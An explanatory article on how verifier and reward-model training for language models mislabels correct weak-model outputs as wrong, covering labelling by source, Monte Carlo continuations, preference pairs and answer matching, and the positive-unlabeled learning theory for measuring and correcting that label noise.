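# Label noise from treating weak-model outputs as wrong in verifier training

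## How unchecked model outputs come to be labelled wrong

A verifier is a model or program that scores an answer, or a single step of reasoning, for correctness. Language models now produce so many long solutions that, according to *Verify to Amplify* (2026), the bottleneck has moved from generating solutions to checking them. For some tasks, a short program can do the checking by comparing a final number with an answer key or running unit tests on code. No such program exists for a financial analysis or a prose argument, so developers train a language model to score them.

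A verifier is trained on examples of right and wrong outputs. The right ones come from textbooks, human experts or a strong model. Wrong ones are harder to get because someone has to establish that they are wrong. Many training pipelines skip that work and label an output wrong because a weak model (one less capable than the source of the right examples) wrote it, a model failed to finish the problem from it, or a matching rule did not find the expected answer in it. But weak models are sometimes right, and labelling their correct outputs wrong trains the verifier to reject good work.

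### How a verifier learns from labels

An outcome reward model is a verifier that scores a whole answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Both put out a probability $p$ of correctness, and training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between that probability and a label $r$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$L = -\left[\, r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p) \,\right]$$

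Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, gives the usual version for outcome reward models. The loss applies at every token (a word or fragment of a word) of the answer, and every token carries the same label, the one for the final result. For a process reward model the loss runs over the $M$ steps of a solution, and each step has its own label $y_i$ and its own predicted probability $p_i$:

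$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

If the verifier gives a correct solution a probability $p$ of 0.9 but the label $r$ is 0, the loss is $-\log 0.1$, about 2.3. With a label of 1, it would have been about 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the verifier's raw score (the number that a sigmoid function turns into $p$) is $p - r$. The mistaken label therefore lowers the score in proportion to 0.9, while the right label would have raised it in proportion to 0.1. The more confident the verifier is in a correct solution, the more a mistaken label lowers its score. Over a large dataset, a flexible verifier's predictions for a given kind of output settle near the fraction of those outputs labelled 1, whatever the reason for the labels.

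One use of a trained verifier is best-of-N selection, in which a model samples N answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. One step wrongly given a low probability is then enough to make a solution lose. For example, three steps at 0.9 give a score of 0.73, while two at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.08.

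The other use is reinforcement learning, where the verifier scores a model's answers to a batch of questions. Training then updates the parameters of this model, called the policy, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The verifier's mistakes therefore change the model that generates the next answers, rather than only affecting the choice among finished ones.

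### Wrong, unchecked and weaker

The discussion below uses one example. Three notebooks cost 4 dollars each and a pen costs 6 dollars. What is the total in dollars? The reference answer is 18. An expert's solution computes 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 + 6 = 18. The first of two samples from a weak model computes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, then 12 + 6 = 18, and gives the total as 18.0. The second adds 4 and 6, multiplies by 3 and gives 30.

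Comparing 30 with 18 shows that the second attempt is wrong. Until someone makes that comparison, both attempts are unchecked, which makes them unlabeled examples. Both also come from a weaker source, but that is as true of the correct attempt as of the wrong one. Pipelines regularly treat being known to be wrong, being unchecked, and coming from a weaker source as the same condition.

Coming from a weaker model is some evidence that an output is wrong, since weaker models err more often. The strength of that evidence depends on the class prior, the share of correct outputs in the unlabeled pool. If the class prior is 0.4, a developer who labels the whole pool as wrong mislabels 40 of every 100 outputs. If it is 0.02, only 2 of every 100 are mislabeled, and the shortcut is nearly harmless. The developer seldom knows which case applies, because finding out would require the checking that the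 shortcut was meant to avoid. Positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics, addresses this situation by training a classifier from known positives and unlabeled examples, without known negatives.

Errors in training labels are distinct from errors made by the trained verifier. A false negative label marks a correct output as wrong, and a false positive label marks a wrong output as correct. A wrongful rejection is a trained verifier's low score for a correct output, and a wrongful acceptance is a high score for a wrong one. Mistaken labels can cause wrongful rejections, but either can occur without the other. A verifier trained on a handful of mislabelled solutions among thousands of similar, correctly labelled ones may still score such solutions high. Even with correct training labels, a verifier may reject a correct answer written in a notation absent from its training data.

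Published work often uses "false negative" both for a trained verifier's wrongful rejections and for correct outputs labelled wrong in its training set. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, defines the false negative rate as $\rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$, where $r^*$ is the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ is the one the verifier gives. This expression is the rate of wrongful rejection when computed on a trained verifier's scores, and the rate of false negative labels when computed on a training set. If a simple rule supplies the reward with no trained verifier, the label is the reward, so labelling errors directly affect the policy's training.

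### Labelling by source

The crudest way to get negative examples is to label each output by its source. Every expert output gets a 1, and every output of the current policy or a weaker model gets a 0. In the notebook problem, the expert's solution gets a 1, and the weak model's two attempts, which reach 18 and 30, both get a 0 without anyone checking their answers.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applied this rule in InversePRM, which labels an expert's actions 1 and those of all earlier versions of the learner 0, because a checker was lacking. Outcome rewards are not always available, and writing them by hand is laborious and error-prone because the designer has to spell out every condition of success and failure. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, similarly argue that tasks with a checker are relatively scarce, while many fields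 without one have abundant expert answers, such as highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) continues the practice, training its judge on reference answers with no correctness labels for the generated ones.

Labelling every policy output as wrong mislabels all the correct ones, so the number of false negatives grows as the policy approaches the expert's accuracy. The errors also follow a pattern that a verifier can exploit. If the expert writes 3 × 4 and the policy writes 4 + 4 + 4, the verifier can reduce its training loss by scoring the phrasing and ignoring the arithmetic. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rejects this labelling for that reason, and counts policy solutions as positive when their answers match the expert's.

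Labelling by source is reasonable in adversarial training, where verifier and policy improve against each other. There, the label 0 is accurate because it means only that an answer came from the policy, and the verifier is supposed to end up guessing once the policy matches the expert. Problems arise when people treat the resulting score as a measure of correctness, as they do when they use it to rank a policy's answers in best-of-N selection.

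### Labelling by failed continuations

Step labels used to come from people. For the dataset PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. This was expensive, even though the labels stopped at the first wrong step of each solution, and the researchers saw no simple way to automate it. Later in 2023, *Math-Shepherd* automated it with a procedure now called Monte Carlo labelling.

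The procedure needs a problem $q$ with a known answer and a completer, which is a model that continues a partial solution. To label step $t$, the completer receives the problem and the first $t$ steps, $x_{1:t}$, and writes $K$ separate continuations, each ending in a final answer. A program compares those answers with the reference. The share that match is

$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the reference answer}}{K}$$

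The soft label is $c_t$ itself. The hard label is 1 (correct) if at least one of the $K$ continuations succeeds ($c_t > 0$) and 0 (incorrect) if all $K$ fail ($c_t = 0$). *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the hard label to *Math-Shepherd* and the soft label to a contemporary system, MiPS. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Qwen team at Alibaba built process reward models this way, using about 500,000 problems and eight continuations per step, and tried both kinds of label.

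Take the weak model's first step, 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, and imagine a very poor completer that tends to multiply the 12 by 6. If two of eight continuations reach 18, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. If none does, both labels are 0, and a true equation enters the training set as an error. For a completer that succeeds from a correct step with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of this false negative label is

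$$(1-p)^K$$

With $K = 8$, that comes to 0.4% when $p$ is 0.5 and 43% when $p$ is 0.1. No current completer would fail eight times on the problem about notebooks and a pen. On a hard competition problem, $p$ can be close to zero, and false negative labels are concentrated there, on correct steps that the completer is too weak to build on. A sound first move in an unusual proof is likely to be mislabelled, especially if a stronger model wrote it and a weaker one has to continue from it. Soft labels produce smaller errors on more steps, since any correct step from which the completer sometimes fails gets a target below 1.

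According to Zhang and colleagues, the fault is that the procedure estimates the chance of future success from a given point, which reinforcement learning calls a value, whereas a process reward model is supposed to assess whether the current step is correct. The label therefore depends partly on the completer's ability. A capable completer may repair a faulty step and still reach the answer, which produces a false positive. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a completer recovering from an obvious mistake in the sixth step. A stronger completer or a larger $K$ should therefore reduce false negatives but may well add false positives. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes Monte Carlo labels as highly sensitive to the model that does the sampling.

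Labelling every step of an $M$-step solution with $K$ continuations per step takes $KM$ continuations. Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut this to the order of $K \log M$ with a binary search for the first error in a solution whose final answer is wrong. They run the completer from the midpoint of the solution. If at least one continuation succeeds, they treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If all fail, they search the first half. They repeat this until one step is left. An eight-step solution with eight continuations per test needs about 24 continuations instead of 64. They collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way without human annotators.

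They state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives. A false zero does more damage here than in step-by-step labelling. Suppose the real error is in step 7 of 8, and the completer fails every time from the correct step 4. The search then moves to steps 1 to 4 and reports one of them as the first error, though all four are correct. In the common scheme that Sun and colleagues describe, every step after the first error also counts as incorrect, so the correct steps that follow, up to step 6, are labelled incorrect too. Zhang's team dropped the later steps from the training data, which limits the damage to one bad label and some lost examples.

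Sun and colleagues also adapted the search to problem difficulty. For hard problems, it starts earlier in the solution, because they found that first errors tend to come early there. It also keeps sampling continuations from the bare problem until each completer has at least ten correct ones. The adaptive search reduced annotation work by 64% compared with a sequential search. The extra sampling directly addresses the false zero, at least for problems the completer can solve.

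### Labelling by preference pair

Some pipelines never attach a 0 or a 1 to an output. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and train a reward model on the difference between its two scores. With $s_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $s_r$ for that of the rejected one, the usual loss, which Lambert derives from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, is

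$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A person may have ranked the pair. In distillation, where a small model learns from a large one, the ranking often comes from the source alone: Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, describe it as common to treat the teacher's response as preferred and the student's as rejected. Their own data show that a developer can do otherwise where a checker exists. Every rejected program in their set failed at least one unit test, and every rejected mathematical solution failed an answer check.

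Without such a check, the expert's notebook solution becomes the chosen response and the weak model's 4 + 4 + 4 solution becomes the rejected one, though both reach 18. This loss is $\log 2$ when their scores are equal and keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, so training keeps pushing one correct solution's score below the other's. The correct responses at risk of being rejected are those to easy prompts, which both models can solve.

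Marking a response as the worse of a pair, however, is a weaker claim than labelling it 0. A reward model can fit the pair harmlessly by scoring the expert's solution slightly above the weak model's and both far above the answer of 30. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) bases a training method on this, pairing responses from weak models and relying on the difference in quality within each pair, whatever the absolute quality of either response. The training recipe for the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same principle and pairs completions with deliberately worse ones. On that reasoning, a correct but clumsier response can rightly be rejected, and the label is wrong only when the two responses are equally good or the weak model's is better. Both projects train the policy directly on the pairs using direct preference optimization, with no separate verifier, so a mislabelled pair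 affects the policy itself.

Cost again explains the appeal. Two models and a list of prompts are all a developer needs.

### Labelling by answer matching

Where a reference answer exists, a program can compare it with the response. If the program compares strings of characters, it correctly marks the weak model's answer of 30 as wrong when the reference answer is 18. But it also marks the model's other attempt, which ended in 18.0, as wrong because the strings "18.0" and "18" differ. That attempt then goes into the training set with the wrong label.

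*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 18 with a dollar sign, 18.0 and a sentence ending in 18 as forms of one correct answer that an extraction rule can miss. *TinyV* (2025) collects cases from a mathematics dataset in which a correct response differed from the reference by a space around an operator, or by writing ∞ for +∞. Because a model tends to reuse the same notation, one that always writes 18.0 may have all of its correct whole-number answers marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that the reference itself can also be wrong or incomplete, in which case a correct response fails however carefully the program compares the two.

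Developers accept this because the check takes little compute and needs no human annotation. Loosening the rule does not always help. *Inference for Reasoning Models* compared rules on one set of outputs. A strict rule that looked for a marked answer line found 1,159 correct answers, and a rule that took the last number in the response found 1,192. A more permissive set of patterns found only 720 because it also picked up numbers from the middle of the working, as it might have done with the 12 in the notebook problem.

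Answer matching is also the usual source of labels for outcome reward models, and Monte Carlo labelling uses it to count successful continuations. If the completer writes 18.0, as the weak model does, and the matching program accepts only 18, all eight continuations from the step 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 count as failures. The step is labelled 0 even though it is correct and the completer solved the problem every time.

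## Theory of learning from correct examples and unlabeled ones

Statisticians studied this problem long before verifier training. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, Bekker and Davis (2018) use medical records as one of their motivating examples. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. They consider counting every unlabeled example as negative the simplest and most naive assumption. It obviously fails, but people often make it because it lets them use standard methods.

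If the known correct solutions are a random sample of all correct solutions, the theory predicts how treating weak-model outputs as wrong changes a verifier's scores and how to undo the change. Expert solutions probably don't meet this condition, and most of the guarantees depend on it.

### Two ways of collecting the data

Let $x$ be an output together with its problem. Let $y = 1$ if the output is correct, and $s = 1$ if it is labeled correct in the training set. Only correct outputs receive $s = 1$, but an output with $s = 0$ may be correct or incorrect.

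In the one-sample setting, the developer starts with a single pool of examples and labels some of the correct ones. Answer matching works this way because the program labels some correct answers and misses others. The share of correct answers it labels, $c = P(s=1 \mid y=1)$, is the labelling frequency.

In the two-sample setting, the developer collects positives and unlabeled examples separately, as in labelling by source. The expert's outputs follow the distribution of correct outputs, $p_+(x)$. The weak model's outputs follow a mixture of correct and wrong ones, where $\pi$ is the class prior:

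$$p(x) = \pi\, p_+(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_-(x)$$

### What the score measures when the pool counts as wrong

Suppose a developer trains a verifier to predict $s$ and reads its score $g(x)$ as a probability of correctness. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out the error for the one-sample setting. An output carries the label 1 only if it is correct and someone labelled it, so

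$$g(x) = P(s=1 \mid x) = P(y=1 \mid x)\, P(s=1 \mid y=1, x) = c \cdot P(y=1 \mid x)$$

The last step assumes that every correct output has the same chance $c$ of being labeled, which the literature calls "selected completely at random". The score is then $c$ times the true probability that the output is correct, so it cannot exceed $c$.

For two separate samples, let $n_p$ be the number of expert outputs, $n_u$ the number of weak-model outputs, and $q(x)$ the probability that an output like $x$ from the weak model's pool is correct. Among training examples that look like $x$, the share from the expert is

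$$g(x) = \frac{n_p\, p_+(x)}{n_p\, p_+(x) + n_u\, p(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{q(x) + \pi\, n_u/n_p}$$

because $q(x) = \pi p_+(x)/p(x)$ by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 expert steps and 1,000 weak-model steps, and 60% of the weak-model steps are correct. For a plainly correct step, $q(x) = 1$ and the score is $1/(1+0.6) = 0.625$. Counting gives the same number, since 1,000 of the 1,600 correct steps in the training set are labeled 1. Further training on such data does not raise the score that minimizes the loss. This maximum score depends on how good the weak model is and how much of its output the developer uses.

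| Expert steps | Weak-model steps | Share of weak-model steps correct | Score of a plainly correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.625 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 60% | 0.25 |

The last row matters in practice because weak-model outputs take little compute to generate, and developers tend to collect many of them. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, a verifier trained on that mixture would reject every correct step.

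### The order of steps survives

In both formulas $g$ rises whenever the true probability rises, so a verifier trained this way still ranks single steps correctly, even though its scores are too low. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this for a wider family of labelling errors that includes both settings. The one-sample setting is label noise with a flip rate of $1-c$ for correct outputs and zero for wrong ones.

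They also showed what happens to the AUC, the probability that a random correct output scores above a random wrong one. If a developer measures it with expert outputs as the correct class and the whole pool as the wrong class, the result is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\pi}{2}$$

At $\pi = 0.6$, a perfect verifier has a measured AUC of 0.70, and one with a true AUC of 0.9 has a measured AUC of 0.66. The verifier with the highest measured AUC also has the highest true AUC, so a developer can choose between verifiers without knowing $\pi$. The same holds for the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. Menon and colleagues found that balanced error is essentially the only measure with this property when the amount of corruption is arbitrary. Ordinary accuracy lacks it because the right cutoff depends on the class prior.

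Learning from such labels also takes more data. In the bounds that Menon and colleagues derive, a given shortfall in fitting the corrupted labels can lead to an AUC shortfall $1/(1-\pi)$ times as large, where $\pi$ is the class prior. This factor is 2.5 when $\pi = 0.6$ and 20 when $\pi = 0.95$.

### Multiplying step scores breaks the order of solutions

A process reward model usually has to rank whole solutions, which Lightman and colleagues did by multiplying the step scores. With correctly labelled data, plainly correct steps score close to 1, so the product stays close to 1 at any length. With a ceiling of 0.625, a correct solution of four steps scores $0.625^4 = 0.15$ and one of ten steps scores $0.625^{10} = 0.009$. The shorter solution scores about 17 times higher, so best-of-N selection would favour it.

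A short wrong solution can also outscore a longer correct one. Suppose that three of its four steps are plainly correct and the fourth has only a 10% chance of being right. That step scores $0.1/(0.1+0.6) = 0.14$, and the whole solution scores 0.035, about four times the score of the correct ten-step solution. With true probabilities, the short solution would score 0.1 and the correct one 1.

Taking the lowest step score instead of the product avoids this, since the same step has the lowest score before and after the distortion. Averaging the logarithms of the scores removes the penalty on length, but the ceiling still compresses high scores more than low ones. A solution with two middling steps can therefore rank above one with a step that is certain and a step that is doubtful, even when the second solution has the higher true product.

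### Rescaling the scores

Elkan and Noto's own remedy is to divide every score by $c$, which returns a plainly correct step to 1. In the two-sample setting the result is the probability of correctness in the expert and weak-model steps taken together. To get the probability for a weak-model step alone, the developer inverts the second formula:

$$q(x) = \pi\,\frac{n_u}{n_p}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

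A step that scores 0.45 in the running example has an even chance of being correct, so the proper cutoff is about 0.45.

Elkan and Noto proposed three estimates of $c$ and recommended the average score that the verifier gives to held-out labelled positives. In a simulation with a true $c$ of 0.2, twenty such examples gave 0.193. They also offered a second remedy, which retrains the classifier and enters each unlabeled example twice, once as a positive with weight $w$ and once as a negative with weight $1-w$, where

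$$w(x) = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

For a plainly correct step in the running example $w = 1$, so the step counts entirely as correct.

They tested both remedies on a protein database, with 2,453 known members of a category and 4,906 unlabeled records. A manual search had found 348 members among the unlabeled records, so they could check the results. A classifier trained on the true labels reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.947, compared with 0.931 for rescaling and 0.942 for reweighting. However, only 7% of the unlabeled records were members, so the label noise was far milder than in a pool of weak-model outputs that is 60% correct.

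The derivation of the recommended estimate of $c$ assumes that every labelled example has a true probability of 1 of being correct, so it doesn't allow for expert outputs that look doubtful. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, call that condition unrealistic. If expert steps look correct with an average probability of 0.9, the estimate is 0.56 instead of 0.625, and a plainly correct step gets a rescaled score of 1.11. The product of ten such scores is 2.9, which favours long solutions unless the developer caps each score at 1. If the estimate is too high, at 0.65, the product is 0.68 for ten correct steps and 0.85 for four, so short solutions are still somewhat favoured.

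### An unbiased estimate of the error

Rescaling corrects the scores after training. Later work instead changes the training loss, so that minimising it on positive and unlabeled examples amounts to minimising the true error.

Write $\ell(t, 1)$ for the loss when a verifier gives raw score $t$ to a correct output, and $\ell(t, 0)$ for the loss when it gives $t$ to a wrong one. The quantity to minimise, called the risk, is the average loss over the weak model's pool:

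$$R = \pi\, E_+[\ell(t,1)] + (1-\pi)\, E_-[\ell(t,0)]$$

The second average runs over wrong outputs, which nobody has identified. But the pool is a mixture, so the average loss from calling the entire pool wrong splits into two parts:

$$E_u[\ell(t,0)] = \pi\, E_+[\ell(t,0)] + (1-\pi)\, E_-[\ell(t,0)]$$

Solving for the missing term and substituting gives

$$R = \pi\, E_+[\ell(t,1)] + E_u[\ell(t,0)] - \pi\, E_+[\ell(t,0)]$$

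Every average is now over expert outputs or the pool. The middle term treats all weak-model outputs as wrong, as the naive method does, and the last term subtracts the part of that loss that comes from correct outputs.

For example, suppose a verifier gives a probability of 0.9 to every correct step and 0.2 to every wrong one, with $\pi = 0.6$. Labeling every step in the pool as wrong gives an average loss of 1.47 per step. Correct steps contribute 1.38 of this, and subtracting it leaves 0.09, the contribution from wrong steps. Adding 0.06, the contribution from correct steps when they are labeled correct, gives a risk of 0.15, the same as with full labels.

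du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, first obtained an unbiased estimate by a narrower route. They expressed the error rate as a weighted trade-off between positives and unlabeled examples, which works with a smooth loss only if $\ell(t,1) + \ell(t,0)$ is constant. The popular hinge loss fails that test and adds a superfluous penalty that grows with the class prior. On a task of telling handwritten zeros from sevens with 90% positives in the pool, the hinge loss classified everything as positive and made 9.9% errors, against 1.8% for a loss that met the condition.

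Losses that meet this condition are not convex, which makes them hard to optimise. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) uses the three-term estimate above to cancel the bias with convex losses. Suitable losses include cross-entropy, the usual loss for verifiers.

### Why flexible networks need a floor

For cross-entropy, $\ell(t,1) - \ell(t,0) = -t$. The unbiased estimate then reduces to

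$$\hat R = -\pi \cdot \text{mean of } t \text{ over expert outputs} \;+\; \text{mean of } \log(1+e^t) \text{ over the pool}$$

A large network can memorise the expert outputs in its training set and then raise their raw scores without limit while keeping the scores of outputs in the pool low. The first term then falls towards minus infinity, so the training loss keeps decreasing even though the verifier has learned nothing more about correctness. A simple model cannot do this, because raising the scores of expert outputs also raises those of similar outputs in the pool.

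Kiryo and colleagues observed the failure in a small network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The estimated risk on the training data went below zero, which no true average loss can do, while the risk on test data rose. Their correction rests on the fact that the second and third terms of the estimate jointly stand for the loss on wrong outputs, which cannot be negative. They therefore put a floor under that part:

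$$\tilde R = \pi\, \hat E_+[\ell(t,1)] + \max\left\{0,\; \hat E_u[\ell(t,0)] - \pi\, \hat E_+[\ell(t,0)]\right\}$$

In training, they compute the bracketed difference on each small batch. If it falls below a set tolerance, they update the model in the direction that raises it, which undoes some of the memorisation. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

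In experiments with deeper networks on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, the unbiased estimator overfitted and the non-negative one did not. The non-negative version also beat ordinary training with labelled negatives on three of the datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. Kiryo and colleagues had set the number of negatives, about 270 for the digits, using a formula under which unlabeled data can have the advantage, so the result does not carry over to projects with many checked negatives. Researchers have since applied the estimator to other problems, including imitation learning. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) applied it to an agent's own behaviour.

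### Where the class prior comes from

Both risk estimators take $\pi$ as given, and an error in it changes what the verifier learns. du Plessis and colleagues showed that a developer who supplies the estimate $\hat\pi$ ends up minimising the error for a different pool, one whose share of correct outputs is

$$\tilde\pi = \frac{2\hat\pi - \pi}{2\hat\pi - 2\pi + 1}$$

If the true prior is 0.6, an estimate of 0.8 has the same effect as a prior of 0.71, and an estimate of 0.4 has the same effect as a prior of 0.33. At an estimate of 0.3, half the true value, the weight on correct outputs falls to zero and learning fails. Underestimating the prior is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it, and a developer who assumes that a weak model is nearly always wrong will underestimate it.

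Kiryo and colleagues also found that understating the prior hurt performance more than overstating it, when they misstated it by up to 20% in either direction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, overstating it by 20% gave the best result. They suggest that a larger prior makes the floor take effect sooner and so limits overfitting.

The data alone cannot determine $\pi$. Suppose that the pool holds 600 correct and 400 wrong steps. The expert steps and the pool would be the same if only 300 of those 600 were correct and the other 300 were wrong but looked exactly like correct steps. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the general point that a missing label may reflect few positives or a low labelling frequency.

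What the data do provide is an upper limit, the largest multiple of the expert distribution that fits inside the pool's distribution. Methods for estimating the prior add an assumption under which the truth equals that limit. Bekker and Davis rank four of these from strongest to weakest:

- Correct and wrong outputs never look alike.
- Some identifiable region, defined by fixing certain features, contains only correct outputs.
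- Some function of the features, of any form, picks out such a region.
- The distribution of wrong outputs does not contain the distribution of correct outputs as a component.

The second is plausible for verifiers, since simple arithmetic steps such as 3 × 4 = 12 are certainly correct. If a well-calibrated verifier scores those steps at 0.625, then $c = 0.625$, and with equal numbers of expert and weak-model steps, $\pi = (1-c)/c = 0.6$. In *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016) instead fit the positive distribution directly to the pool, with a penalty that compensates for the missing negatives.

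A developer who can check a few outputs does not need this theory to estimate the class prior. Grading 200 randomly drawn weak-model outputs by hand gives the prior to within about seven percentage points. This seems better for most verifier projects, because a weak verifier may be unable to tell a fluent wrong solution from a right one.

In some applications, the class prior has no clear meaning. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the non-negative estimator to fit a language model to one user, treating that user's texts as positive and other people's as unlabeled. It replaces the class prior with an empirical coefficient for how much the user's preferences overlap with other people's.

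### When expert outputs are not a random sample

All the results so far assume that expert outputs are a random sample of correct outputs. If instead the chance of a label depends on what the output looks like, Elkan and Noto's constant $c$ becomes a function $e(x)$, called the propensity score, and

$$g(x) = e(x)\cdot P(y=1 \mid x)$$

A high score can then mean that an output is probably correct or that it resembles what experts write.

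As a result, the order can break. Suppose experts nearly always write 3 × 4 while the weak model prefers 4 + 4 + 4, and the arithmetic is hard enough that the verifier can judge a step only by its form. Again there are 1,000 expert steps and 1,000 weak-model steps, and 600 of the weak-model steps are correct.

| Form of the step | Expert | Weak model, correct | Weak model, wrong | Verifier's score | Share correct in the pool |
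|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 950 | 100 | 150 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Repeated addition | 50 | 500 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The verifier strongly prefers the form that is more often wrong when the weak model uses it. Dividing the scores by a constant does not change that order. The unbiased estimator does not correct it either. It counts 95% of the pool's 600 correct steps, or 570, as multiplications, although the pool contains only 250 multiplications. It therefore pushes the scores of multiplications up without limit and treats all but 30 of the 750 additions as wrong. Such an impossible count is at least a warning that the assumption has failed.

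A verifier that could check each step perfectly would be safer. It would score a correct addition at 50/550, or 0.09, and a wrong step at 0, so it would still rank the correct step slightly higher. Selection bias therefore does the most harm on problems where the verifier cannot check steps reliably and relies on surface cues.

Problem difficulty produces a similar bias even when expert and weak-model outputs match in style. An expert set usually covers both easy and hard problems, but a weak model's correct answers come mostly from easy ones. Suppose the weak model is right 95% of the time on easy problems and 5% of the time on hard ones, and each problem has as many expert outputs as weak-model ones. The verifier would then give a clearly correct answer a score of 0.51 on an easy problem and 0.95 on a hard one. This does not affect best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same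 problem. However, a single acceptance threshold for all problems would reject correct answers mainly on problems the weak model usually gets right.

Some labelling biases do not change how examples rank by their probability of being correct. Under Bekker and Davis's "probabilistic gap" condition, positives that look more like negatives are less likely to be labelled. The propensity, which is the chance that a positive is labelled, then rises with the true probability of being positive, so their product, the overall probability of being labelled, rises too. Monte Carlo labelling would satisfy this condition if completers failed most often after the correct steps that look most doubtful. An obviously valid first step in a very hard problem violates it, because the completer still fails. Answer matching also violates it when it rejects a correct answer only because of its notation.

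Selecting "reliable negatives" from the unlabeled pool can still mislabel correct solutions as wrong. One method hides some known positives in the pool as "spies", trains a classifier that treats the whole pool as negative, and keeps as negatives only the examples that score below every spy. If the spies are expert solutions, correct weak-model solutions in another style may score below all of them and be kept as negatives.

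A developer could correct for the propensities if they knew how often each kind of correct output appears among the expert's. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either estimate these propensities or make overly restrictive assumptions about them. Much current work still assumes that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, pretrained a small transformer on synthetic datasets in which labeled and unlabeled positives share one distribution. It beat four standard methods on average in AUC and accuracy over 20 benchmarks with the same property, so it remains unclear how well it would work when experts favor some kinds of correct output.

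### Unlabeled outputs against checked wrong ones

Checking outputs costs money, so a developer may ask how many checked wrong outputs a pool of unlabeled ones is worth. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on the error of the two approaches. With $n_p$ positives in both cases, $n_u$ unlabeled examples in one and $n_-$ labelled negatives in the other, the bound for unlabeled data is tighter when

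$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_p}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_-}}$$

In the running example, 1,000 unlabeled steps are more useful than a set of confirmed wrong steps only if that set has 62 or fewer. The limit rises to 326 with 100,000 unlabeled steps and to 444 with an unlimited number. Since 40% of the weak model's steps are wrong, a developer would find 62 wrong ones by checking about 155. Unlabeled data are much more useful when the weak model is usually wrong. At a class prior of 0.1, 100,000 unlabeled steps are as useful as about 20,000 confirmed wrong ones, but the naive labels are then mostly right.

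These figures are rough guides because they compare bounds that may be loose, and they assume a known class prior, randomly selected positives and a restricted class of models. Kiryo and colleagues point out that the bounds become trivial for a sufficiently flexible network.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, built a common benchmark because published experiments used inconsistent settings. No algorithm won on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods remained strong. Many algorithms had been tuned on a validation set with labelled negatives, even though positive-unlabeled learning assumes that none are available.

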